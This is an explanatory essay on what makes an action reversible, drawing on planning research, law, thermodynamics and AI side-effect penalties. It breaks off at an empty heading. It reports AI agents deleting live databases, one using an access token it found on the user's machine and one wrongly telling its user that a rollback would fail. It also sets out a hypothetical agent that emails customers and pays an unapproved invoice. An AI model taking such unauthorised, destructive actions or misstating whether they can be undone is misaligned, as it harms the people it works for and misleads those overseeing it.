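# What makes an action reversible: restoring states, undoing consequences, the cost of reversal and who can carry it out

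## What it means to reverse an action

Reversing an action means returning things, in some respect, to how they were before it. Planning researchers in computer science, lawyers, bankers and doctors all use this idea, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. A planning researcher asks whether some series of steps returns a system to an earlier state. A court may ask whether money can make up for what happened, and a bank may ask whether its rules still allow it to recall a payment. These questions can have different answers for the same action, so the word "reversible" is ambiguous on its own.

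Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent for office work. An agent is an AI system that can operate software tools as well as write text. Someone asks it to draft next quarter's prices. By mistake, it overwrites the sales staff's shared price list, emails the new list to 1,200 customers, and pays a supplier $18,000 on an unapproved invoice. An hour later, the manager finds out and wants all of it reversed.

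### Four questions

Reversing an action requires choosing what to restore. For the price list, the obvious choice is the contents of the file. For the email, it could be the copies in customers' mailboxes, what customers now believe about the prices, or the orders they have placed because of that belief. One must also choose between restoring the situation before the action and creating the situation that would exist now if the action had never happened. Suppose a clerk was going to correct three prices at half past nine and the agent's action prevented it. Restoring the nine o'clock list would leave out those corrections, which the company's list would otherwise have by now. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that drafts rules of international law, considered both definitions when it wrote about how a state must repair a wrong. It chose restoring the earlier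 situation, partly because this avoids having to investigate what would have happened.

With an AI agent, reversal could also mean restoring the agent's own memory. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how far an agent can revise work already under way, separates what the agent has learned from what it has changed in the outside world, because the two roll back differently. If the wholesaler reset its agent to nine o'clock, the agent would have no record of the email, but the customers would still have read it. The reset also wouldn't recover the time and computation spent that morning.

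Reversals differ in how much they cost, how long they take and how likely they are to succeed. If the spreadsheet software keeps old versions, restoring the list takes a minute. The supplier might return the $18,000 the same day, argue about it for weeks, or go bankrupt before repaying it. A reversal can be possible in principle but so expensive or uncertain that nobody attempts it.

Who can reverse an action depends on which effect is being undone. A clerk can restore the list, but the money has to come back from the supplier or through a bank, and no one can make 1,200 people forget a number. The parties may also be wrong about whether an action can be reversed. When an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, it told the user that a rollback would not work, but according to Fortune (2025), the user then recovered the data by hand.

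Someone who is able to reverse an action may not be permitted to. A bank's engineers may well have the technical means to change a balance in a supplier's account, but the payment system's rules determine whether they may use them. Similarly, an agent may still have write access to a price list after a manager has told it to touch nothing.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which sorts AI agents' tools into five classes of reversibility, sets a demanding standard for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever took the action must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of past actions can meet the first condition and still fail the other two. By this standard, the wholesaler's overwritten list was restorable until the agent emailed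 it out.

### States, actions and policies

Research on planning and on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards) describes actions and their effects using a few basic terms. A *state* is a description of a system at one moment. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines a state by giving a value to every variable on a list chosen by the modeller. An *action* is a step that may change those values and is available only when its preconditions hold. For example, an order must exist before anyone can cancel it. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions based on the current state.

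A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action in each state, the probabilities of the states that may come next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on what happened earlier. The standard form also has a reward for each action in each state and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Neither is needed to ask whether a state can be reached again. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard form to study AI side effects.

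The wholesaler's price list example has three states. In *Right*, the file holds the right prices and no customer has the wrong ones. In *Wrong*, the file holds the wrong prices, but they have not left the office. In *Sent*, customers have the wrong prices, whatever the file holds. Suppose restoring the old version of the file fails one time in twenty because of a software glitch.

| State | Action | What comes next |
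|---|---|---|
| Right | overwrite the file | Wrong, probability 1 |
| Wrong | restore the old version | Right, probability 0.95; Wrong, probability 0.05 |
| Wrong | email the list | Sent, probability 1 |
| Sent | restore the old version | Sent, probability 1 |

The policy "whenever the file is wrong, restore the old version" leads from *Wrong* back to *Right* with probability 0.95 on the first try and 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975 within two tries. The probability of returning to *Right* from *Sent* is zero under every policy, because no action in the table leads out of *Sent*.

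Now strike the customers from the description and keep only the file. *Sent* is no longer a separate state, emailing the list changes nothing that the model records, and restoring the old version brings back the earlier state completely. Events in the office are exactly as before. Whoever chose the variables settled much of the answer in advance, which is worth remembering whenever a formal result pronounces an action reversible. (At the far end, a description that includes everything makes every action irreversible.)

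Canonaco and colleagues use a closely related model that lists an action's possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Such a model can show that a return to the earlier state is possible, or that a policy guarantees it, but not how likely a return is when it isn't guaranteed.

### Cancelling, stopping and substituting

People often use "reversing" to describe other things, such as cancelling an action before it takes effect. Suppose the $18,000 payment to the supplier is queued for the bank's evening run, and the manager withdraws the instruction at noon. The money never moves, so there is no earlier bank balance to restore.

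Whether a step reverses an action or prevents it depends on what one counts as the action. In a shopping example from Canonaco and colleagues, an agent can cancel an order that has not shipped, but once it has shipped the agent has to return the goods, which costs ten times as much as any other step. Cancelling before shipment is part of reversing the order, but it prevents the shipment.

Software designers can let users cancel an action by delaying its effects. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, which was hosted by the cloud provider Railway. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, explains that the agent sent the deletion command using an access token it found on the user's machine, and that Railway's system carried it out as it would any authenticated request. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of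 AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), customers who deleted the same kind of storage through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to cancel, while a command through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes. Undoing a deletion within those 48 hours means stopping it before it is complete, which is much easier than recovering the data afterwards.

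Stopping an action also differs from reversing it. If the manager halts the mailing after 700 messages, she spares 500 customers but does nothing for the 700 already messaged. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) separates the two duties. Article 30 requires a state to cease a continuing wrongful act, and Article 35 requires restitution, which means re-establishing the earlier situation. The official commentary, in the United Nations' *Article 30. Cessation and non-repetition*, notes that the results can look identical, as when a state frees hostages. However, a state is excused from restitution if the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit, and this exception doesn't apply to the duty to stop.

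The same commentary discusses a case in which going back to an earlier state would have been feasible but pointless, the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990. New Zealand wanted France to send two agents back to detention on the island of Hao, where they had been due to spend three years. The tribunal held that the fixed term had run out, so there was no ongoing breach to end. The commentary adds that returning the agents would have been of no use to New Zealand once France had no duty to keep them there.

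If no one can restore the earlier situation, a substitute may be enough. The 2001 Articles put restitution first and require money for any financially assessable damage that restitution does not repair. For injury that neither can repair, they require "satisfaction", which may be an apology. The International Law Commission cites a 1928 judgment about a factory at Chorzów, under which the responsible state had to restore the factory or, if that was impossible, pay its value.

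In this context, lawyers use "compensation" to mean money, while software engineers use it for any further action that leads to an acceptable substitute for the earlier state. The broader sense is more useful for AI agents. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary graphical programs, gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification. The wholesaler's version would be an email saying "please ignore this morning's prices". This would lead to a state missing from the table rather than back to *Right*, because customers would have read two emails instead of none and some might trust the next price list a little less. In the paper's design, the rollback screen marks the effects that the system cannot compensate for automatically, so that users do not assume everything can be reversed.

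Whether a substitute is acceptable also depends on who judges it. The manager may be content with the correction, but a customer who has already quoted the wrong price to his own client may not be.

### Reversibility and severity

How bad an action is and whether anyone can reverse it are separate questions, though people often confuse them. PocketOS got its data back, apparently in full, but Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that it had by then been through a 30-hour outage. The deletion turned out to be reversible, but recovering the data did not undo the outage. Similarly, if the wholesaler gets its $18,000 back after ten days but could not pay its staff in the meantime, the refund restores little beyond its bank balance.

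It is just as common for an irreversible action to be harmless. If the agent had emailed a list with one price off by a cent, it could not have taken that email back either, but nobody would have cared. Krakovna and colleagues found a technical form of this problem in a proposed penalty for AI agents, which grows as the starting state becomes harder to reach. An agent that breaks one vase can no longer return to the starting state, so it incurs the maximum penalty. Breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing to the penalty, which therefore gives the agent no reason to stop at one. They also point out that some tasks require irreversible actions, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

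Rules do not always separate how hard an outcome is to reverse from how harmful it is. When the European Commission decides which uses of AI to add to the EU AI Act's high-risk list, a separate criterion is how easily an outcome can be corrected or reversed. But under the same clause, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights shall not count as easily reversible. A regulator may have good reason to stop companies from excusing such harm on the ground that they could correct it later. Still, a finding that an outcome is "not easily reversible" under this clause may reflect the kind of harm involved, and need not mean that the outcome would be hard to undo.

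### Why the question became practical

Once AI systems could edit files, send messages and spend money as well as answer questions, someone had to decide which actions they may take without asking. Reversibility is an attractive criterion. Canonaco and colleagues propose that an agent may go ahead where a policy guarantees a return to the earlier state at a small, bounded cost, and should ask a human where no acceptable guarantee exists. Their shopping agent could put an item in the cart on its own but might need approval to place an order that only an expensive product return could reverse.

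Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an AI agent) from customers' traffic between late 2025 and early 2026. About 0.8% of them, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure is rough because Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls, judged each one in isolation, and could not always tell a real action from a simulated one. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where keeping old versions is routine, so the share could well be higher in sales or finance.

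People can easily mistake a record of a payment for a way to reverse it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a system for purchases by AI agents, keeps records that can show what information each participant had if a transaction is disputed. The full headline of Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) adds that this doesn't help when the agent buys something its owner did not approve. With such records, the wholesaler could show that nobody had approved the $18,000 invoice, but it would still have to get the money back from the supplier.

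## Why every action is irreversible in the strict sense

Suppose the wholesaler's clerk restores the old price list at ten o'clock, before the agent has emailed the list to anyone, and every character in the file is the same as it was at nine. An hour has still passed, the server has used electricity and written new lines in its logs, the clerk remembers the mistake, and the air in the office has moved. If reversing an action meant undoing all of these changes too, the overwriting would be irreversible, and so would every other action.

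### The argument

1. An action is strictly reversible only if some later action can bring back the complete earlier state.
2. The complete state includes the time, the way energy is spread around, what everyone remembers and the position of every particle.
3. No later action can bring back all of these.
4. Therefore no action is strictly reversible.

Step 1 is a definition, which nobody has to accept. Step 3 holds if even one item on the list cannot be recovered, but some items support it more firmly than others.

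Every action is irreversible in the strict sense because the time it takes cannot be recovered. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that if Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, Jones never gets the afternoon back. A government that builds a highway in May can tear it up later, but it cannot go back and use the land for something else in May. Waiting is also irreversible. If officials delay an Alaskan oil project for five years, nobody can later supply the oil that people would have had in those years. When the description of an action includes its date, even doing nothing is irreversible, so the strict sense is of little use for sorting actions.

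Physicists usually leave the date out of the description of a state. In *Three Concepts of Irreversibility and Three Versions of the Second Law*, the philosopher of physics Jos Uffink (2006) represents a process as a path through a set of possible states, with time as a label along the path. A pendulum can then be in the same state on Monday and on Tuesday.

Memories support the claim that every action is irreversible less strongly than they seem to. Restoring a person's mind to its state an hour earlier would require erasing an hour of memory. Nobody can do that to a person, but anyone with the right access can do it to a software agent. The argument from memory therefore depends on current technology, and it doesn't apply to actions that no one noticed. Showing that every action is irreversible also requires an argument from physics.

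### Energy and particles

Uffink separates several meanings of "irreversible" in physics. The relevant one, which he calls irrecoverability and traces to Lord Kelvin in 1852, is that no process starting from the final state fully restores the initial one. Max Planck took this to be the essence of the second law of thermodynamics. The surroundings must be restored too. If an action takes a system from state *s* to *s′* and its surroundings from *Z* to *Z′*, it is reversible in Planck's sense only if some process leads from (*s′*, *Z′*) back to (*s*, *Z*). That process need not retrace the original steps.

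Suppose the clerk pushes a heavy crate across the warehouse and then pushes it back. The crate is where it was, but friction has warmed the floor on both trips. To restore the original state completely, someone would have to draw that heat out of the floor and turn all of it back into work, with no other effect anywhere. Kelvin's principle, one form of the second law of thermodynamics, is that no process can do this. A refrigeration unit could cool the floor, but it would use electricity and warm the air around it.

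Physicists track irreversibility using entropy, which is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit a given large-scale description. In Planck's formulation, every natural process increases the total entropy of all the bodies involved, except in a limiting case where the total stays the same. Completely undoing the effects of friction would require the total to fall. People can lower the entropy of one part of the world, but only by raising it more somewhere else.

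This strongly supports Step 3 but does not prove it. Uffink objects that Planck argued only about fluids and then extended the conclusion to all of nature without proof. He also notes that an ideal harmonic oscillator, such as a weight bouncing on a perfect frictionless spring, is reversible in Planck's sense. But every human action burns food, and most involve friction or an electric current, so this exception gives little reason to think that any human action can be completely undone.

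The obstacle to restoring particle positions is different. Nobody has the means to reverse the motion of every molecule of air in an office, so here Step 3 rests on what people can do. The laws of classical mechanics work equally well in both directions of time, so if someone could reverse the velocity of every particle in a sealed room, the particles would run back through their earlier positions. However, a law can permit a process that never happens. Uffink's example is that the sun never rises in the west, although celestial mechanics allows it.

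Planck's argument about complete recovery treats the state of a fluid as fixed by its energy and volume. A litre of gas that has regained its old energy and volume therefore counts as fully restored, even though its molecules are in different places. So thermodynamics, which supplies the best evidence that nothing is strictly reversible, ignores an enormous number of differences in how molecules are arranged.

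### The standard of sameness

If a nuclear war and the opening of a door are both irreversible, the word doesn't help us choose between them. In *Irreversible loss*, the political philosopher Kai Spiekermann (2022) considers the objection that the concept is empty because all processes are, in a sense, irreversible, and proposes a conception meant to avoid it. Any such conception has to ignore some differences between the original state and the restored one.

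A description of the state can easily be too coarse, as in the price-list model that left out the customers. If a gallery describes its collection only as "forty paintings", it can reverse the burning of a Rembrandt by buying any other painting. If a description is so coarse that it has only one state, every action is reversible, because no action changes the state.

Whether an action is reversible depends on a *standard of sameness*, a rule for which differences between two states to ignore. Let *s* ~ *t* mean that the standard treats the states *s* and *t* as the same. An action that leads from *s* to *s′* is reversible under that standard if some later course of action leads from *s′* to a state *t* such that *t* ~ *s*. If ~ means identity in every detail, the argument above applies and no action is reversible, while every action is reversible if ~ holds between any two states. Loosening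 the standard can add reversible actions but never remove any, because states that count as the same under the stricter standard also count as the same under the looser one. Two people can therefore agree on every physical fact about an action and still disagree about whether it is reversible, because they use different standards.

If a standard for restoring a state allows a margin of error, that margin should be measured from the original state, because small errors can accumulate. Suppose a technician refills a tank of salt solution every day and accepts any mixture whose salt concentration is within 1% of the previous day's. If each mixture is 1% saltier than the last, every refill passes, but after fifty days the solution is nearly two-thirds saltier than the original (1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64).

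### Armstrong's bucket

*Reversible changes*, a short post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2019), illustrates this with a robot that has to reach a destination on the far side of a shallow pool. A bucket of water with a slightly different balance of salts stands at the near edge. The robot's fastest route is to run straight through the pool, kicking the bucket into it on the way. Is the spill reversible?

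If people care only about roughly how much water is in the bucket, the robot can refill it from the pool. If they care about the exact balance of salts, restoring it takes a lot of difficult work. If they care about having the same molecules, no one can reverse the kick. Once the water from a ten-litre bucket has mixed into a 50,000-litre pool, a refilled bucket will contain about two millilitres of the original water.

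In Armstrong's example, a robot spills a bucket of water into a pool, and how exactly the water must be restored depends on who cares about it. It might be ordinary water, water carefully salt-balanced for an industrial process, or the water from an adored husband's last bath. The robot's movements, the pool and the splash are the same in all three cases. Armstrong concludes that no measure of irreversibility or low impact can work without including some human preferences.

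In an addition to the post, Armstrong rejects the idea that a cautious robot should walk round every bucket. For almost any action, one can invent somebody who would regard it as a terrible and permanent loss, so a robot that avoided every such action could do nothing. Doing nothing also permanently closes off possibilities, as Sunstein's oil example shows.

Armstrong's conclusion is slightly too broad. Preferences affect which standard someone picks, such as "the same salts to within 1%", but whether the robot can meet that standard depends only on chemistry and equipment. He also wants the measure to determine when kicking the bucket is forbidden, allowed or mandatory. That depends partly on how much the errand matters, which is a separate question from whether the water can be put back. But he doesn't ask for a full account of human values. In the comments, he argues that people with very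 different values can agree on what counts as low impact, so a designer needs to account for only some of their values.

### Replies to Armstrong

Victoria Krakovna, who led the 2018 paper on side effects, replied that a designer can distinguish the buckets in two ways. The first is to adjust how heavily the impact penalty counts against the task reward. Suppose the shortcut is worth 4 points to the robot and losing the bucket's contents carries a penalty of 10. If the penalty counts in full, the robot walks round the bucket. If it counts at a tenth, the robot kicks the bucket, as one would want if it were on its way to put out a fire. The second is to give some states more weight than others, so that losing the chance to return to "bath water intact" carries a larger penalty than losing the chance to return to "tap water intact".

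Armstrong agreed with both suggestions, but only the second deals with his example. On any one errand, the trade-off between penalty and reward is the same whatever is in the bucket, so adjusting it can't protect the bath water while sacrificing the tap water. Giving states different weights can do this, and those weights reflect what people care about. Krakovna thought a designer might not have to ask anyone for the weights, because the starting state contains clues, such as seals and labels on things people want to keep. She later told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure that is both useful and independent of human values is probably impossible, although she wasn't sure how much she liked the bucket as an example.

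Alex Turner thought Armstrong was focusing on the wrong thing. Turner had proposed attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. He wrote that the method "doesn't care much at all about literal reversibility". Its purpose is to stop an agent from taking power away from people, so that they can still get it to do what they want, and this doesn't require thinking about molecules. He added that the robot runs no real risk by leaving the bucket alone. Armstrong agreed about the pool but replied that in other situations the robot has to kick the equivalent of the bucket.

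Krakovna then restated the disagreement in a way that both men praised. Turner and Armstrong agree if Turner's method uses human preferences to select those other goals. Otherwise, the method may penalize spilling a precious bucket and a worthless one equally. Turner still thought they disagreed more deeply about what the method needs to achieve, and he may well be right that preventing a seizure of power matters far more than preserving bath water. But his reply does little to settle what "reversible" means, because a robot could leave everyone's power intact and still pour the widow's water into the pool.

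Another commenter, Michael Cohen, tried to show that Turner's method could work without preferences. He argued that most conceivable goals don't depend on particular atoms, but that losing a useful mixture would make many of them harder to achieve, by roughly the cost of making it again. Losing an expensive salt solution would then attract a larger penalty than losing a cheap one. Cohen was unsure that the method works this way. If it does, it handles the industrial bucket but fails on the bath water, which has no replacement cost because nobody can replace it, and matters to hardly any of the possible goals.

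Donald Hobson made the most ambitious attempt to leave out human judgement. He proposed comparing states only by features that help predict the future, such as the total energy of a system or the positions of the large bodies in a solar system. A number computed by scrambling together the positions of all the atoms would not qualify, because a moment later it gives no usable information. A robot would have one hour to act and another to reverse what it did. We would then check whether the predictive features match what they would have been if it had done nothing.

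Hobson's approach gives sensible answers where Armstrong's three standards might seem arbitrary. Suppose that someone will later tip the bucket into a nuclear reactor, which will explode if the salts are slightly off. Refilling the bucket from the pool then doesn't count as reversal, because although the bucket and water are no different from any others, the wrong salts now lead to a large and predictable change. The approach also handles a puzzle that Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put to Krakovna. A butterfly's wingbeat may change all the weather on Earth a year later, yet it hardly seems a side effect in the way that deliberately steering a hurricane does. Hobson's explanation is that nobody can predict what the wingbeat will do, whereas someone steering a hurricane knows where it is going.

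Armstrong replied that people's ideas of "similar enough" don't follow the physics. If someone just needs a liquid, purple-tinted alcohol will do, but for the widow any change to the water is irreversible. Hobson insisted that he was appealing only to future consequences, and suggested the amount of energy affected as a simpler test. But that test would treat steering a hurricane into a city much like steering one away from it. It would also miss the switch of the bath water, particularly if the widow never learned of it. Hobson called the proposal a rough sketch and said he wouldn't be surprised if nothing of the kind worked.

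Armstrong's point about the bucket therefore still holds. Cohen and Hobson show that designers can get further than one might expect without asking what anyone wants, at least where a loss is hard to make good or has large physical effects. But they miss things that people value for their history.

### Literal and important irreversibility

Philosophers and lawyers had reached similar conclusions about environmental harm some years earlier. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. For each, he asks what sort of thing it applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly a value judgement. Separating the senses is useful because a speaker can easily prove a claim in one sense and then rely on it in another. For example, entropy rises when a surgeon sets a broken leg, but a patient who asks whether the injury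 is irreversible wants to know whether they will walk again.

Sunstein thinks that environmentalists who call a harm irreversible usually have one of two ideas in mind. The first, from economics, is *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. He uses an example from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in which the authorities must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it.

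Suppose logging a forest would bring in $50 million, while the forest left standing has a 30% chance of being worth $120 million and a 70% chance of being worth $10 million. On average, the standing forest is worth $43 million (0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 10), so logging looks better. But if the authorities will know the true value in a year, they can wait, then keep the forest if it is worth $120 million and log it otherwise. Waiting is worth $71 million on average (0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 50), ignoring the cost of the delay. That is $21 million more than logging now, so they should be willing to pay up to that much to keep the choice open. If they could restore the forest at no cost, they would have no reason to wait.

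Option value doesn't always favour the environment. Economists call an investment irreversible when the investor can't get the money back, and this is true of much of the spending on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. A government that builds the wrong equipment can't recover the money, but if it waits, it may be stuck with the extra warming. As Sunstein notes, every option may involve irreversible losses, and someone has to compare how large and how likely they are.

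His second idea comes from environmental ethics. When people mourn an extinct species, they mean that something unique is gone and that money is a different kind of thing from what was lost. This doesn't make the species infinitely valuable, since people trade such goods against others all the time. Sunstein cites the view that an artificial watercourse can't adequately replace a wild river, because people valued the river partly for its origin and history. By this standard, which is also the widow's, an engineer could match the old river's flow, fish and chemistry and still not replace it.

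The two ideas require different standards of sameness. For option value, only differences that might affect a later decision count, so a replanted forest is good enough if it serves every future purpose equally well. Under the other idea, a replanted forest may never be good enough. Sunstein returned to the point a decade later in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), where he writes that a loss is irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation or if the available remedy is not enough. He adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy is enough.

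Scientists often don't say what they mean by "irreversible". Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 articles that relied substantially on one or both terms and found that about three-quarters gave no definition. Some authors used "irreversible" for changes that no one could ever reverse, such as extinction. Others meant only that recovery would take too long on some human timescale. An ice sheet, for example, might grow back over geological time, but the species that died out with it would not. The choice of timescale can determine whether a change counts as irreversible. Two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a "political" horizon of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

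Among the definitions that Buhr and colleagues found, one from a 2022 climate study by Schwinger and colleagues is unusually explicit about which state to compare with and which differences to ignore. The study concerns overshoot, in which people emit too much carbon dioxide and later remove the excess. An aspect of the climate counts as reversible if its average state after the overshoot lies within the natural variability of a comparison case with the same total emissions and no overshoot. The comparison case also includes warming, so a climate could pass the test and still be hotter than before the emissions began.

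## Returning to an earlier state: definitions from planning and reinforcement learning

Automated planning is the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal. In a planning model, two states are the same if every variable the modeller included has the same value in both. Whether an action is reversible then depends on whether the available actions can lead back to the earlier state. Researchers have defined this condition in several ways, and an action can be reversible under one definition and irreversible under another.

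### Inverse actions and reverse plans

Some actions have an *inverse*, a single action that undoes them. A robot that moves from one room to another can usually move back. Daum, Torralba and colleagues, in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (2016), contrast this with a flight between two cities. Flying back does not undo the flight, because both legs burn fuel. But the crew can undo it with a sequence of actions, called a *reverse plan*. They refuel, fly back and refuel again, which returns the plane to its original city with its original amount of fuel.

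A reverse plan need not retrace the original route. In *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021) describe a truck on one-way roads. After driving from A to B, it can't go back the same way, but it may be able to reach A through C. If no chain of roads leads from B to A, the drive is irreversible.

Early work on reverse plans was about recovering from mistakes. *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring* (Eiter, Erdem and Faber, 2004) gives the example of a shopping agent that takes the wrong, more expensive milk from the shelf. If it notices the mistake before reaching the cashier, it can put the milk back, take the right one and carry on with the rest of its plan. *Undoing the effects of action sequences* (Eiter, Erdem and Faber, 2008) treats the general problem of undoing several actions at once. A reverse plan for a sequence must lead from the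 state after the sequence to the state just before it, whatever that earlier state was.

Undoing a whole sequence can take less work than undoing each step. In the 2004 paper's toy world, an agent can carry a block precisely or throw it inaccurately. Suppose it throws a block, carries it, throws it again and carries it somewhere else. Carrying the block back to its first location undoes all four actions. It doesn't matter that the throws were inaccurate, because the agent can pick the block up wherever it landed.

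Planning normally starts with a known goal, but Eiter and colleagues emphasise that an agent looking for a reverse plan may not know which state it came from.

### One plan for every state, or one for each

*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) proposes a broad definition that covers the earlier ones. Let γ(*s*, *a*) be the state that results from taking action *a* in state *s*, and let *S* be a set of states.

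- The action *a* is *reversible* over *S* if, for every state *s* in *S* where *a* is available, there is a sequence of actions π such that γ(γ(*s*, *a*), π) = *s*.
- It is *uniformly reversible* over *S* if a single π does this for every such *s*.

If *S* contains all states, the action is *universally* reversible, or universally and uniformly reversible if one plan works everywhere.

Suppose a thermostat has two settings, low and high, and someone sets it to low without looking. If it was on high, setting it back to high undoes the action. If it was already on low, doing nothing leaves it as it was. Each case has a plan that restores the earlier setting, so the action is reversible, but it isn't uniformly reversible because the two cases need different plans. Someone who knows only that the thermostat is now on low can't tell which plan to use.

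The wholesaler's overwritten price list has the same problem. The file now holds the agent's prices whatever it held before, so a clerk with every necessary tool but no record of the old prices could not restore them. A complete version history solves this by making the old contents part of the present state, so "restore the previous version" works whatever they were. Ordinary, non-uniform reversibility therefore establishes that some plan restores the earlier state, but not that someone who sees only the present state could identify that plan.

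An action's precondition can also supply the missing information. "Drive from A to B" is available only when the truck is at A, so anyone undoing it knows where to return the truck, whereas "Go to B" is available from anywhere and doesn't reveal the starting point. Chrpa and colleagues turn this into a test for actions that change only variables mentioned in their own preconditions. If every variable has at least two possible values, such an action is universally and uniformly reversible exactly when some reverse plan involves only those variables. Testing the truck's drive therefore requires considering only the roads, not the cargo.

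The right plan for undoing an action sometimes depends on a part of the state that the action didn't change. In a satellite problem that Daum and colleagues discuss, switching an instrument back on after it has been switched off loses its calibration. To recalibrate it, the satellite must turn to a calibration target, and how it does so depends on where it is pointing. Their undo plans can therefore include observations and branch on what the agent sees. This is weaker than having one fixed sequence of actions, but it is good enough for an agent that can observe before it acts.

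Daum and colleagues also relax the requirement to return to exactly the earlier state. They call an action *rectifiable* if the agent can always reach a state in which everything that was true before is true again, perhaps along with other things. In one test problem, rewinding a film moves a counter off zero, and no action can unwind the film. But the agent can reset the counter, which restores everything that was true before and leaves the film rewound. A rewound film can therefore stand in for an unwound one, but not the reverse. The definition also assumes that extra facts never cause problems. This holds in many planning problems, but not when the extra fact is, for example, an additional payment to a supplier.

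### How hard it is to check

Morak and colleagues showed that checking whether an action is reversible is as hard as planning. Both problems are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the description. Known methods may still need exponential time.

Deciding whether an action is reversible is at least as hard as deciding whether a planning problem has a solution. The proof adds two actions to any planning problem. "Start" is available only in a special blank state and puts the world into the problem's initial state. "Finish" is available only when the goal holds and returns the world to the blank state. The only way to undo "start" is to reach the goal and then apply "finish", so "start" is reversible exactly when the planning problem has a solution. Morak and colleagues found that checking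 reversibility with reverse plans of polynomial length is harder than planning with the same limit.

Checking can be even harder for general templates such as "load any package onto any truck". Morak, Chrpa and colleagues proved in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (2026) that no algorithm can decide every such case when the set of relevant states may be described by any sentence of first-order logic. But if one reverse plan has to work from every state, the problem is again PSPACE-complete.

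These results concern the worst cases. Eiter and colleagues developed one practical response, which is to compute a library of reverse plans in advance. When something goes wrong, the agent only has to look up and combine these plans, which takes polynomial time.

### Actions with several possible outcomes

Returning to an earlier state is less certain when an action can have different outcomes. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) defines two levels of reversibility for this case. An action is *weakly* reversible if, after each possible outcome, some policy has a chance of leading back to the earlier state. It is *strongly* reversible if some policy guarantees the return. The guarantee assumes that an outcome that keeps being possible eventually happens, which planning researchers call *fairness*.

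Their example is airing a room, which opens both the window and the door when both start closed. Closing the door may fail and leave it open, and closing the window may break the glass, which no available action can repair. Airing the room is weakly reversible, because both might close properly, but not strongly reversible, because the window might break.

Now suppose that the window breaks only if someone closes it in a draught, with the door open. Someone can then safely undo the airing by trying to close the door until it stays closed, and then closing the window. The door may take many attempts, but under fairness it closes eventually, so airing the room is strongly reversible. If the door had been open at the start, the airing would still be only weakly reversible. Closing the door first wouldn't help, because the only action that reopens it is airing the room, which also opens the window.

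Fairness sets no limit on the number of attempts, and Canonaco and colleagues therefore add a budget for the cost of reversal.

An action can be weakly reversible even when the chance of reversing it is too small to rely on. In another example from Med and colleagues, a machine at a bowling alley sets all the pins upright. Rolling a ball weakly reverses this, whatever the earlier arrangement was, because the ball might knock down exactly the pins that were down before. This single roll is a uniform policy that requires no memory of the earlier state, but it may fail. A player who remembers the arrangement could keep resetting the pins and rolling again until the right ones fell, which is guaranteed to work under fairness.

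Tossing a coin shows why a uniform guarantee can be impossible. Whichever side the coin showed before, one can keep tossing it until that side comes up again. But a policy chooses actions from the present state alone, so no single policy works for both sides. When the coin shows heads, the policy would have to stop if the coin started on heads and toss again if it started on tails. Med, Morak and colleagues (2025), in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, found that checking weak reversibility is PSPACE-complete, as in the deterministic case, while checking strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete. The worst-case time for checking strong reversibility therefore provably grows faster than any polynomial.

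The 2024 paper also tested 20 standard planning domains. On average, about 33% of a domain's actions were irreversible from every state. For about 35%, a single policy weakly reversed the action from every state, and nearly all of these were strongly reversible as well. For most of the rest, about 24% of all actions, the tests showed that no single policy guarantees a return from every state, but left open whether the actions were reversible in a weaker sense. Unlike in the bowling alley, then, weak reversibility ("might work") and strong reversibility ("will work") rarely differed among the actions that the method could fully classify, although they may differ among the others. This may reflect how people design benchmark problems as much as anything about reversibility.

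Under the formal definition, an action is *irreversible* in a state if no policy offers a way back to that state from all of the action's possible outcomes, so a single outcome with no way back is enough. Closing a window that might break is irreversible even if the window breaks only once in a thousand times. Because the model doesn't include probabilities, it treats this window the same as one that breaks almost every time.

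### The degree of reversibility

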